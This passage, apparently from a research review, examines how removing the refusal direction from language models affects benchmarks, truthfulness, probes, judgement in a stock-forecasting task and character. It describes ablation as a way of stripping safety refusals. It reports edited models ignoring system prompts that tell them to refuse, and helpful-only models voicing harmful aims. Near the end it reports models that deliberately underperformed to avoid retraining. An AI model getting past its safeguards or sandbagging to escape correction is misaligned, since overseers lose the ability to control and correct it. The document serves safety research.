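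Edited models published by other people are better evidence that refusal can be removed without much other damage. Young found four such models that refused fewer harmful prompts than any of the study's own edits of the same originals. One refused only 0.7 percent. Each model's average benchmark score stayed within a point of its original's. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* likewise attributes part of the damage to imprecise directions, which overlap with unrelated abilities and style, rather than to the loss of refusal itself.

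The largest losses in the 2026 study came from an additional experiment. In four models, Young corrected one kind of edit for the rescaling described above, which can bring back part of a deleted direction. All four then refused less, but the average score fell by 8.1 points in OLMo-2-32B and by 21.4 in Gemma-4-31B. Gemma's scores on the two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, fell by 53.0 and 33.6 points, while the published average implies that its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, hardly changed. Someone who relied on mathematics as the most sensitive check, based on the 2025 comparison, would have judged this model undamaged.

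Young accepted only edits with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1, and both of these models met that limit. Across 56 edited models, the rank correlation between first-token divergence and the change in average score was −0.03, practically zero. The limit may explain part of this, since a narrow range of divergences makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, the finding is evidence against treating a low divergence as a guarantee that benchmark scores are preserved.

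A second measure tracked changes in benchmark scores better. Young took the original model's answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated the probability that each edited model assigned to every token in them. The average drop in log-probability shows how far the edited model departs from the original over whole answers. Its correlation with the change in benchmark score was moderate, at −0.48, so the measure can help flag suspect models but can't replace testing their abilities directly.

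### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four of them before and after refusal removal. Two were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and the others were Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The benchmarks were AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for strong school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning tasks).

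The edited models did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 percent of the original score. If the edits had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, ten or more of the twelve would fall only about 2 percent of the time. That figure is rough because three results from the same model aren't independent. The size of each loss is also imprecise. The 2025 AIME had 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

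These losses are larger than most of those in the chat models. Longer reasoning could explain the difference, though none of these studies tests this. Scoring a multiple-choice question may require the model's output at only one token. A competition problem can take thousands of tokens, and directional ablation changes the activations at every one. Any altered token then becomes part of the text the model continues from.

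A small drop in accuracy per step could compound over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 200 steps, all of which must be right, and the edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9 to 99.8 percent. Accuracy on one-step questions would fall by only 0.1 points, but the chance of completing all 200 steps correctly would fall from 82 to 67 percent. Yi-1.5-9B's results fit this pattern. The edit lowered its score by 18.81 points on GSM8K, where it had to write out its working, but by only 1.56 points on MMLU.

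The arithmetic holds only if the model never fixes an error, but reasoning models often check their work and go back, which could limit the damage or even reduce it. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that MMLU scores with full reasoning stayed mostly stable after editing, apart from an unexplained drop in Qwen3-14B. Length also doesn't explain why the corrected edit of Gemma-4-31B ruined performance on short programming tasks but not on worked mathematics. The benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty as well as length, and the chat and reasoning models were trained differently.

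Editing may also lower scores by preventing models from finishing some answers. On harmful prompts, the share of reasoning that exceeded the token limit rose in all four models after the edit used for the benchmarks, but only slightly, from between 0.3 and 2.4 percent to between 2.4 and 4.1 percent. At those rates, unfinished reasoning could explain only a small part of a 30 percent loss, although hard benchmark problems may take longer and exceed the limit more often. A different version of the edit left 39.9 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning unfinished, and some of the text repeated endlessly or turned into gibberish.

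The length hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. Many recent models have a setting that switches reasoning off, so a researcher could give the same questions to an original model and its edited version with reasoning on and off. If length is responsible, the gap between their scores should be wider with reasoning on. Until someone runs this test, a good MMLU score is weak evidence that an edited model is a faithful proxy on long problems. On tasks that require long reasoning, the edited model's scores may well understate the original's ability.

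### Fidelity depends on how refusal was trained

Models usually refuse in one or two stock sentences. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal along one direction and makes it easy to remove. They trained three small models to write extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, then decline and explain the ethical reason. The training set paired 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then removed the refusal direction from both the original and the retrained version of each model.

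| Model | MMLU, ordinary refusals | MMLU, extended refusals | Coherent replies, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47.5 → 46.8 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 100 → 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 100 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.9 → 59.6 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 100 → 96.2 |

Before editing, the ordinary and extended-refusal versions of each model scored within 1.3 points of each other on MMLU. Editing then lowered the scores of the extended-refusal versions of Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B by about five points, compared with about one point for the ordinary versions. For Qwen2.5 3B, the extended-refusal version lost less than the ordinary one. Editing made all three extended-refusal models less coherent, while the ordinary ones stayed fully coherent. The extended-refusal version of Qwen2.5 1.5B also became much worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its perplexity, a measure of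 prediction error, rose from 26.7 to 49.5, compared with a rise from 24.1 to 24.7 in the ordinary version.

The edit failed to remove refusal from the extended-refusal models, which still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions. In the ordinary models, refusal fell to between 14 and 21 percent. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended-refusal training had spread refusal over more of the model and tied it more closely to general abilities. Consistent with this, they found that ablation reduced the distance between the average final activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 26 to 38 percent in the ordinary models, but by only 10 to 18 percent in the extended-refusal models.

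Some of the extra damage may come from how the researchers chose the edits. For each model, they tried many candidate directions and kept the one that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70 percent of replies coherent. In an ordinary model, this rule selects a direction that works well and does little harm. In a model where no direction works well, it may select a destructive one because it lowers the refusal rate slightly more than the others. The comparison still matters in practice, because anyone making a proxy has to choose an edit by some rule like this.

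A good result for one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for another, even one with the same architecture and the same score before the edit. Developers seldom publish their refusal training in enough detail to predict how an edit will turn out. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies before answering, which may be why one version of the edit left 40 percent of its reasoning unfinished. But the model differs from the other three reasoning models in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish that this training was the cause.

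### What an average score can hide

Two models can have the same score and give different answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) documents this for compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Accuracy usually changed by 2 percent or less, but the share of answers that changed, which the paper calls flips, could be 5 percent or more. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. A modification makes 21 of the right answers wrong and changes 63 of the wrong answers, and a third of those 63, or 21, become right. The modified model still scores 700, but 84 of its answers differ from the original's.

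The size of this problem for edited models is unknown, because compression differs from refusal removal and the comparisons described above report only scores, not counts of flips. Flips matter little for a claim about the original's overall level, but they matter more when a tester wants to know whether the original can answer a particular question, since it may have gotten wrong some of the questions the edited model gets right. Counting flips also requires a baseline, because a model can change its answers for trivial technical reasons. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small compressed model, gets this baseline by rerunning the uncompressed model with the questions grouped and ordered differently.

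Refusal removal can also raise scores because many chat models decline some harmless questions by mistake. These refusals became significantly less common in 41 of the 42 edited models in Young's 2026 study. If a benchmark includes a few such questions, the edited model gains marks by answering them, which can hide a loss of ability elsewhere. An average over several benchmarks can hide a larger loss. One edited version of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on MBPP, but none of the 42 models lost more than 4.2 points on average.

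Marking rules can hide a real loss or create an apparent one. Young's 2025 comparison accepted GSM8K answers only in the prescribed form, so an edited model got no credit for a correct answer laid out differently. The 2026 study used a more flexible rule. Some of the 18.81-point loss in Yi-1.5-9B could therefore come from a change of format, and marking the stored answers again under a looser rule would show how much. Format may also have contributed to the collapse of Gemma-4-31B on programming tests, because a correct program can fail if the model surrounds it with text that the marking software can't run. A change of format is a much less serious fault than a loss of ability for a tester who wants to know what the original can do.

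Another reason easy tests can hide losses is that the same drop in ability lowers a score near 100 percent less than one near 50 percent. Under the formula introduced earlier, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Suppose that a = 1 and an edit lowers the model's ability θ by 0.5. On a question so easy that θ − b was 4 before the edit, the probability of success falls from 98.2 to 97.1 percent. On a question that the original model gets right half the time, it falls from 50 to 38 percent. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 90.8 percent on GSM8K, against 91.2 for the original, but this small difference is less reassuring than it would be on harder problems. Difficulty could also help explain why the reasoning models lost more, since their benchmarks were much harder than GSM8K, even if the length of their reasoning made no difference.

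## What the edited model knows and what it says

Arditi and colleagues found that removing refusal lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 of their models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was the exception to the small, mixed changes in early chat models. The edit may have destroyed some of a model's knowledge, or it may have left the information intact but made the model more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. In the second case, the edited model would still be a good proxy for the original's knowledge but a poor one for its answers.

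### A small drop that recurs

In the largest model of each family, the drop ranged from 1.0 points in Llama-2 70B to 3.5 in Yi 34B. These figures come from the multiple-choice version of the test, which lists true and false answers to each question and scores the model by the share of probability it gives to the true ones. A three-point drop therefore doesn't mean that the model gets three more questions in every hundred wrong. If the share on a question falls from 60 to 57 percent, the score falls by three points, but the model still gives the true answers more probability than the false ones.

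A change of one or two points in a single model could easily be due to chance. But if each score were as likely to rise as to fall, all 13 would fall about once in 8,000 times. The models answered the same questions and many share a developer, so the real probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the same drop in seven models. They ablated the difference-in-means direction and, separately, a direction they had optimised with a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless prompts. The table gives the TruthfulQA scores.

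| Model | Original | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The average loss was 5.6 points with the difference-in-means direction and 3.1 with the optimised direction, so part of the loss depends on which direction is used. None of these models lost more than 2.6 points on MMLU, ARC or GSM8K.

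Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, edited two models once each. TruthfulQA scores fell from 62.9 to 60.2 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 55.0 to 50.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, while both models' GSM8K scores rose slightly. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) reports that TruthfulQA fell from 43.95 to 41.78 in Llama-2 13B after a different kind of edit, which reshapes the whole distribution of activations on harmful prompts to match the harmless ones. The model's ARC and GSM8K scores also fell, by 2.2 and 6.6 points.

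### Questions close to refusal

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the score falls because many of the questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The test's categories include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation.

Some chat models decline a large share of the questions. *DeCoRe* (2024) reports that when the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, Llama-3 8B replies "I have no comment" to 44 percent of the questions and Llama-3 70B to 53 percent. The usual scoring counts this reply as truthful because it asserts nothing false. In *Listen to the Layers* (2026), a Llama-3 8B model scored 66.0 percent for truthfulness, with "no comment" on 13.5 percent of the questions. Excluding those replies, it scored 60.7 percent. If an edit made this model answer every question, and it did as well on the newly answered questions as on the others, its score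 would fall to 60.7 percent even though it had forgotten nothing and changed none of the answers it was already giving.

Refusals can't fully explain the drop in score, because the score also falls on the multiple-choice version, where a model can't decline to answer. The standard prompt for written answers includes "I have no comment" as a sample reply, so some models may be imitating the sample rather than refusing.

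A looser form of the explanation could still apply to multiple choice. The true answer often contradicts the question's premise, as in "nothing in particular happens" or "there is no evidence". A model that has become less inclined to object might give such answers less probability. Its disposition would then have changed rather than its knowledge, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

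### Measuring knowledge and answers separately

A model's answers can change a great deal while its knowledge stays the same. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) edited the activations of LLaMA-7B and raised its share of true written answers on TruthfulQA from 31.6 to 54.5 percent. The researchers derived each edit from one half of the questions and tested it on the other half, so the edit can't simply have supplied the answers. The share of informative answers fell only from 96.7 to 93.3 percent, so the model didn't just become evasive.

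Different prompting can have a similar effect without any edit. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on censored topics. With ordinary prompts, the model scored 15.3 out of 100 for honesty, and 37.6 percent of its replies contained lies. Another prompting method raised the score to 82.6 and cut the share of replies with lies to 5.6 percent.

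A researcher can test whether removing refusal changed what a model knows or only what it says by measuring both before and after the edit. A linear probe trained on true and false statements indicates whether the model's activations still distinguish them, and the model's answers show which statements it favours. If the edit erased knowledge, probe accuracy and answers should both get worse, but if it changed only what the model says, the answers should get worse while probe accuracy stays the same.

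A draft essay from July 2026 reports this comparison. An online forum automatically rejected the draft under its rule against writing produced with a language model's help. That rule does not concern the experiment, but the results come from a single edit of each model, so they need replication before they can support any general conclusion.

The draft pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, so a model can't succeed by spotting the odd one out in a longer list. In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, probe accuracy went from 0.873 to 0.867 after the edit, a difference that could be chance. The share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 0.499 to 0.463, a net loss of about 28 questions. This shift towards false answers stayed about the same size after a statistical correction for the answers' length, word frequency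 and fluency, so a preference for smoother or more familiar wording doesn't seem to explain it. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B showed no significant drop in how often they preferred the true answer.

The effect was larger when the models wrote freely. The share of answers containing at least one falsehood rose from 18.6 to 30.6 percent in Qwen and from 42.2 to 47.7 percent in Llama, but barely changed in Gemma, from 31.5 to 30.8 percent. When asked who wrote the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen model replied that no composer is on record, while the edited model confidently named someone. Much of the increase came from invented details like this in otherwise correct answers.

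Longer answers would also produce that pattern. A single false claim made an answer count as false, so an answer with more claims had more chances to be counted as false. If every sentence had a 5 percent chance of containing a falsehood, 18.5 percent of four-sentence answers would contain one, compared with 30.2 percent of seven-sentence answers. Those numbers are invented, but they come close to the Qwen result without making any sentence less reliable. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found that, on its decision task, edited models wrote longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Counting falsehoods per claim instead of per answer would show how much of the increase comes from length.

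Length can also mislead the AI models that grade such answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) took 140 answers that human annotators had accepted as correct and cut each one to its core. The AI judge then accepted 45 answers it had wrongly flagged before, and flagged only 4 it had previously accepted. In the July draft, two AI judges had to agree before an answer counted as false, but both could share this bias.

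Kabir and Tiganj provide a partial check with questions about things that don't exist. Their edited Qwen model treated the invented things as real in 75.5 percent of cases, up from 60.8 percent in the original. For Llama, the rate fell slightly, from 16.0 to 12.5 percent. The Qwen result is consistent with the draft's account of a model that makes things up more readily after editing, although the two studies used different Qwen models. The Llama result is not, even though Llama lost more than Qwen on TruthfulQA in Kabir and Tiganj's tests. The draft's null result for Gemma is also hard to reconcile with the 8.3 points that Gemma 2 9B lost in the table above. The two studies scored the test differently and made their own edits, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

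The drop in multiple-choice scores is therefore well established. It plausibly reflects a change in what the model says rather than a loss of knowledge, but the only direct evidence comes from two models in one draft. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) offers some indirect support, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, while making the model less likely to refuse open-ended versions of the questions. In practice, an edited model's correct answers are still good evidence of what the original knows, but its rate of false statements is a poor estimate of the original's.

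### What a probe can and cannot show

A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. In the draft, the original Qwen model preferred the true answer only half the time, while the probe was right 87 percent of the time. Even before the edit, much of what the probe could read evidently did not determine the model's answers. The fact that this information survived the edit is therefore limited evidence about why the answers got worse.

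Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by removing the direction that carries it and, for comparison, a random direction. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) did this with the language model Minerva-7B, on 116 prompts that the model answered truthfully. Removing the direction for the correct word eliminated the truth from 99 answers, while removing a random direction of equal size eliminated it from 3. The paper presents this as a check that the method works rather than as a discovery, since deleting a word's direction should make that word disappear. A similar test of a truth probe's direction, in both the original and the edited model, would show whether the edit had weakened the link between that direction and the answers.

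Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. True answers to TruthfulQA questions often contain a denial, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect words such as "no" and "not". Removing refusal doesn't change the statements, so such a probe could stay just as accurate even if the model had lost every relevant fact. One safeguard is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, since only the probe's advantage over that classifier is evidence of what the model itself has computed.

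Removing refusal from a model could also lower the accuracy of a probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly, making the model seem to have lost knowledge it still has. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained such probes and grouped refusals with wrong answers, so a probe could do well merely by detecting that the model was about to decline. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe beat the best prediction from the prompt alone by 24.9 percentage points on one set of questions. The advantage was still 20.8 points without the refusals, so refusal accounted for about 17 percent of it. In Qwen3, refusal appeared to explain much more of the advantage.

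The result also depends on whether the researcher trains a new probe after the edit or reuses the old one. An old probe may fail even though the information is still available, because the edit moved it to a slightly different direction. A new probe may find information that the later layers don't use. Running both would help distinguish these cases, but only for statements like those in the training set. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that probes for truthfulness generalise poorly to new material, and argues that models often lack the internal information needed to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A probe that works on simple geography is therefore weak evidence about what a model knows of medicine.

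### What a low KL divergence certifies

The edited Qwen model in the July draft had a KL divergence of 0.034 from its original on ordinary prompts, about a third of the limit Young used to accept edits. A model's answers can still change when the divergence is this low, because KL divergence measures how far probabilities move, not whether the preferred answer changes.

Suppose the original gives the true answer a probability of 0.55 and the false one 0.45, and the edit swaps the two. The model now prefers the falsehood. The divergence is

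0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.02 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now suppose that the true answer starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.85. The probability has moved by the same amount and the model still gives the right answer, but the divergence is 0.07, more than three times as large. The measure is thus least sensitive where the original is close to undecided, which is where a small push is most likely to reverse the answer.

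Averaging can hide the change further. If the edit reversed one answer in ten in this way and left the rest unchanged, the average divergence would be 0.002. Researchers also usually measure KL divergence on ordinary harmless prompts, which may not include any of the affected questions. Arditi and colleagues used 32 such prompts and looked only at the first token of each reply. If the affected questions make up 1 percent of ordinary prompts, a random sample of 32 has a 72 percent chance of containing none.

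A low divergence limits how far any outcome's probability can have moved. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D nats allows a shift of at most √(D/2). For 0.02 nats the bound is 0.1, which is the size of the shift in the example. For the draft's 0.034 nats it is about 0.13, and for Young's limit of 0.1 nats it is about 0.22. When D is an average over prompts, the formula bounds only the average shift, so the shift on individual prompts can be larger.

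This guarantee covers only the tokens the researcher measured, and divergence adds up over the length of a reply. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.2 nats over 200 tokens. By the same inequality, that allows the share of replies with some property, such as containing a falsehood, to shift by up to 32 percentage points. If a model samples its replies, a rise in false answers from 18.6 to 30.6 percent could come from as little as 0.042 nats over the whole reply, or about 0.0002 per token. The models in the draft always wrote the most probable token, so where two tokens were nearly tied, an even smaller change could have led to a different answer.

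Keeping the divergence low is still worthwhile. Wollschläger and colleagues penalized KL divergence over about 30 tokens of the replies to harmless prompts, and the direction they trained this way did less damage to TruthfulQA scores in every model, though the scores still fell by 1.8 to 4.4 points. A low KL divergence means that the edited model's probabilities are close to the original's, on average, for prompts like those in the sample and at the tokens measured. The two models may still give different answers to close questions or differ in truthfulness over a whole reply.

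## Judgement and character in tasks where refusal plays no part

Many TruthfulQA questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss, so a change in the answers might just be the intended change applying slightly too broadly. A task that never triggers a refusal avoids this ambiguity, because any difference between the original and the edited model must be a side effect.

A task meant to show that a model's judgement has changed should also offer little reward for skill. Otherwise, the edited model might act differently only because it has become less able. Both models must receive the same input through the same software. The independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła designed the study in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* around these requirements.

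### Forecasting share prices

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which AI models discuss companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Four models write briefs on a company, eight more debate its prospects in pairs, and a "research director" then bets on whether the share price will rise or fall. The price's direction over a single week is close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two directors reflects their inclinations rather than their skill.

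Fafuła kept the briefs and debates fixed and changed only the model that played the director. The four models were a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and an edited version of each. The same outside publisher released both edited versions. Each model judged 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. No model refused, even on a first attempt.

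Given identical evidence, the edited Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Share prices tend to move together within a week, so Fafuła estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole weeks, treating the experiment as only 18 independent observations. The intervals are therefore wider than one might expect from 5,400 decisions.

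The 15.4 percent rise in the Warsaw index of large companies over the period can't explain the gap, since the original and edited models were forecasting the same market. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. But the rising market could make optimism look like skill. Among large companies, the edited Gemma model's bets gained an average of 0.57 percent in rising weeks and lost 0.61 percent in falling ones, while the original's average stayed near zero in both. Someone who scored only the rising weeks might have concluded that the edit had improved the model's forecasting.

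Lost ability is an unlikely explanation too. Every reply from all four models was in the required format, and the two Qwen models did equally well on every instruction-following check. The edited Gemma model did worse than the original on one check, giving a specific price or level that would change its answer in 85 percent of replies, compared with 95 percent for the original.

Fafuła argues that the edit can't have revealed an opinion that refusal was suppressing, because the original never refused. This is not certain, because ablation also removes any weak refusal signal that a harmless prompt produces. If that signal makes a model slightly more cautious about risky bets, removing it would make the model more optimistic. The optimism would still be a side effect, but it would have a fairly simple cause. Fafuła proposes checking this by measuring how far the refusal direction overlaps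 with a direction for optimism or caution.

### Planned and exploratory results

Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered three predictions: the edited models would bet on a rise more often, report low confidence less often, and express less doubt when asked to write one sentence against their own decision. Only the first held up in the planned test. The second failed because hardly any decision by any model had a confidence at or below the registered threshold of 0.45. The third became exploratory because the plan required Fafuła to finalize the list of doubt words before the run, and this wasn't done.

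That lapse matters because the result depends on which words are on the list. In the edited models' self-critiques, words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen, while concessions such as "although" became more common in both. If the list includes both kinds of word, measured doubt rises in Gemma and falls in Qwen.

The edited models' self-critiques were also longer, by 4.0 words in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen, which lowers the rate of doubt words per 100 words even if their number stays the same. Length alone could explain the fall in Qwen only if its original self-critiques averaged between four and five words, which is implausible for a full sentence. Gemma's would have had to average about eleven or twelve words, so length could account for more of the change there.

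On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Both changes are statistically significant, but Gemma's is tiny. A clearer sign of lower confidence in Gemma is that the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16 to 30 percent, though Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data. Because the edit made Qwen considerably more confident but not Gemma, a researcher can't correct an edited model's confidence by subtracting a standard amount.

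The edited Gemma model reported less confidence than the original but was no more likely to change its call between repetitions. All four models gave the same call in all five repetitions in 91 to 95 percent of cases. The largest change in the experiment was in the choice of forecast horizon. The original Qwen model chose one week, the shortest available, about 95 percent of the time, and the edited one did so about 55 percent of the time. Both Gemma models almost always chose one week.

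The registered result is good evidence that these two edited models differ from their originals in judgement, but weaker evidence that removing refusal caused the difference. The publisher hasn't fully disclosed how it makes its edited models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used two other models from the same publisher, and describes them as lightly trained after the ablation to repair damage. If the models in the stock experiment were also trained this way, some of their optimism could come from that training. The experiment also used only one task, in Polish, with the models in one role. A more general tendency to be positive or agreeable would have produced the same bets.

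### Two software errors that looked like side effects

When Fafuła compared uncompressed models in the main experiment, the edited Gemma model reported low confidence more often than its original. In an earlier pilot, the edited model's low-confidence decisions had disappeared, but that pilot used compressed versions of the two models, each compressed with different software. Compression alone can change a model's answers, so the pilot could not separate the effect of the edit from that of the software. The pilot's decisions were also less stable, with its five repetitions disagreeing in 45 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the main experiment.

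The main experiment also had an error. The edited Gemma model came with an older chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the exact text a model reads. The older template wrapped the instructions in brackets and turned line breaks into visible codes, so the original and edited models were reading different text. Fafuła noticed the error because the two models had received different numbers of tokens. He discarded the run and collected all 5,400 decisions again with the original model's template. The token counts for the two Qwen models matched in all 1,080 combinations of company and week.

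Either error could have been published as an effect of removing refusal. Fafuła concludes that such errors are typical in studies that use edited models published by other people. Two cases in one project can't show how common the errors are, but many studies download such models, and few report checking that the models received identical tokens. Researchers can easily check this by printing the exact tokens each model receives.

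### Character in helpful-only models

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) looks at character more broadly. It tests five models that comply with requests most models refuse. Three are helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude models, and a fourth, Jinx, is a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B. The fifth is a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with its refusal direction ablated. Some of the tests involve harmful requests, but others involve only requests that a model would normally accept.

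The edited Qwen model, Jinx and the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 all showed some signs of misalignment, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice in situations that didn't call for either. Jinx was often the most blatant, recommending crimes and wishing for world domination. Sonnet 4 did this far less often, and usually wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

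The edited Qwen model also tended to support users who expressed delusions, as did three of the other four. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a model trained not to refuse may also learn not to question absurd statements. A similar effect could explain the edited models' lower TruthfulQA scores.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, told them to refuse, though they could follow other system prompts. These models have therefore lost more than the habit of refusing by default.

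Ablation has this effect more in some models than in others. Arditi and colleagues found that an edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6 percent under its default one, which asks for safe answers. The same safety instructions hardly affected an edited Qwen 7B, which still complied with 75.5 percent. Across 12 system prompts, compliance averaged 30.0 percent for the Llama model, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7 percent for the Qwen model, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. An edited model may therefore be a poor stand-in for studying how the original follows safety instructions, and a result from one model family is weak evidence about another.

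### Comparison with further training

To find out where the faults come from, Khursheed and colleagues trained three models of their own on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve ability. These models developed many of the same faults. They showed some misalignment, validated delusions and ignored instructions to refuse. They also often expressed regret about a harmful answer when the user later asked about it. The same amount of training on harmless material didn't cause obvious misalignment, so the examples of compliance seem to be responsible.

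A helpful-only model can also have narrow faults that are hard to anticipate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal tests, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. Further training on harmless text written by people made this worse.

The style of the training examples may matter as much as their content. A researcher who commented on the study by Khursheed and colleagues had run similar experiments for a week and found far more misalignment when the example answers were enthusiastic or obedient than when they were plain. This would be a reason to prefer ablation, which uses no example answers, but the edited Qwen model had some of the same faults. Unless that model had also received repair training, the examples can't be the only cause, and disturbing a direction linked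 to safety may be enough to cause them, though one edited model is too little evidence to be sure.

Khursheed and colleagues also found that better training could reduce most of the faults. They wrote a description of a coherent character that consistently helps with everything, and trained models on questions and answers about it. Some models also learned from invented documents based on the description. The resulting models showed less misalignment, expressed less regret and were better at following a system prompt that told them to refuse, but they still often validated delusions. Those trained on the invented documents also had a new fault. They deliberately did badly on arithmetic when a good result might lead to retraining.

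Most of these faults therefore depend on how a developer makes a model compliant. Ablation alone cannot apply the remedy. A researcher could add character training afterwards, but the model would then differ from the original in many other ways.

### Answers to censored questions

The clearest example of a misleading proxy involves questions that are politically sensitive in China. Chinese developers train their models to avoid such questions or answer them in line with the government's position. In a discussion below their article, Khursheed and colleagues gave the share of responses in which each model refused or followed the government's line. The last column of the table covers the remaining responses.

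| Model | Refused | Followed the government's line | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5, with reasoning | 21.0% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Edited Qwen3.5, with reasoning | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Original Qwen3.5, without reasoning | 20.0% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Edited Qwen3.5, without reasoning | 0% | 91.5% | 8.5% |

The edit eliminated refusals, as intended. With reasoning on, refusals fell by 21 percentage points, but answers that followed the government's line rose by 24, and answers that neither refused nor followed the line became slightly rarer. With reasoning off, answers that followed the line also replaced most of the refusals, but answers that did neither rose by 8 points. The three helpful-only Claude models followed the line in at most 6.7 percent of responses, so the scoring doesn't label every answer as pro-government.

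If training has taught a model both to refuse and to repeat the official position, removing the refusals leaves it still repeating that position. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found an explicit error or an empty response for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. More often, the model replaced critical language with official framing. A tester who sees only an edited version of such a model therefore has poor grounds for thinking that it reveals what the original believed but declined to say.

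*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Lin, 2024) reports an earlier case of this pattern in an edited version of a smaller Qwen model. The edited model refused only about 20 percent of roughly 95 English questions that the original reliably refused, but many of its new answers repeated the Chinese government's position. For example, it called the internment camps in Xinjiang a complete lie. The original refused the same questions far less often in Chinese, and the edited model's English answers tended to match the original's Chinese answers.

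The edited model therefore faithfully showed, in English, how the original answers when it doesn't refuse. The Qwen3.5 figures are roughly consistent with this. With reasoning on, the original followed the government's line in 92 percent of the responses it didn't refuse, compared with 96.5 percent for the edited model. With reasoning off, the figures were 99 percent for the original and 91.5 percent for the edited model. But neither edited model shows what its original would have said without its censorship training.

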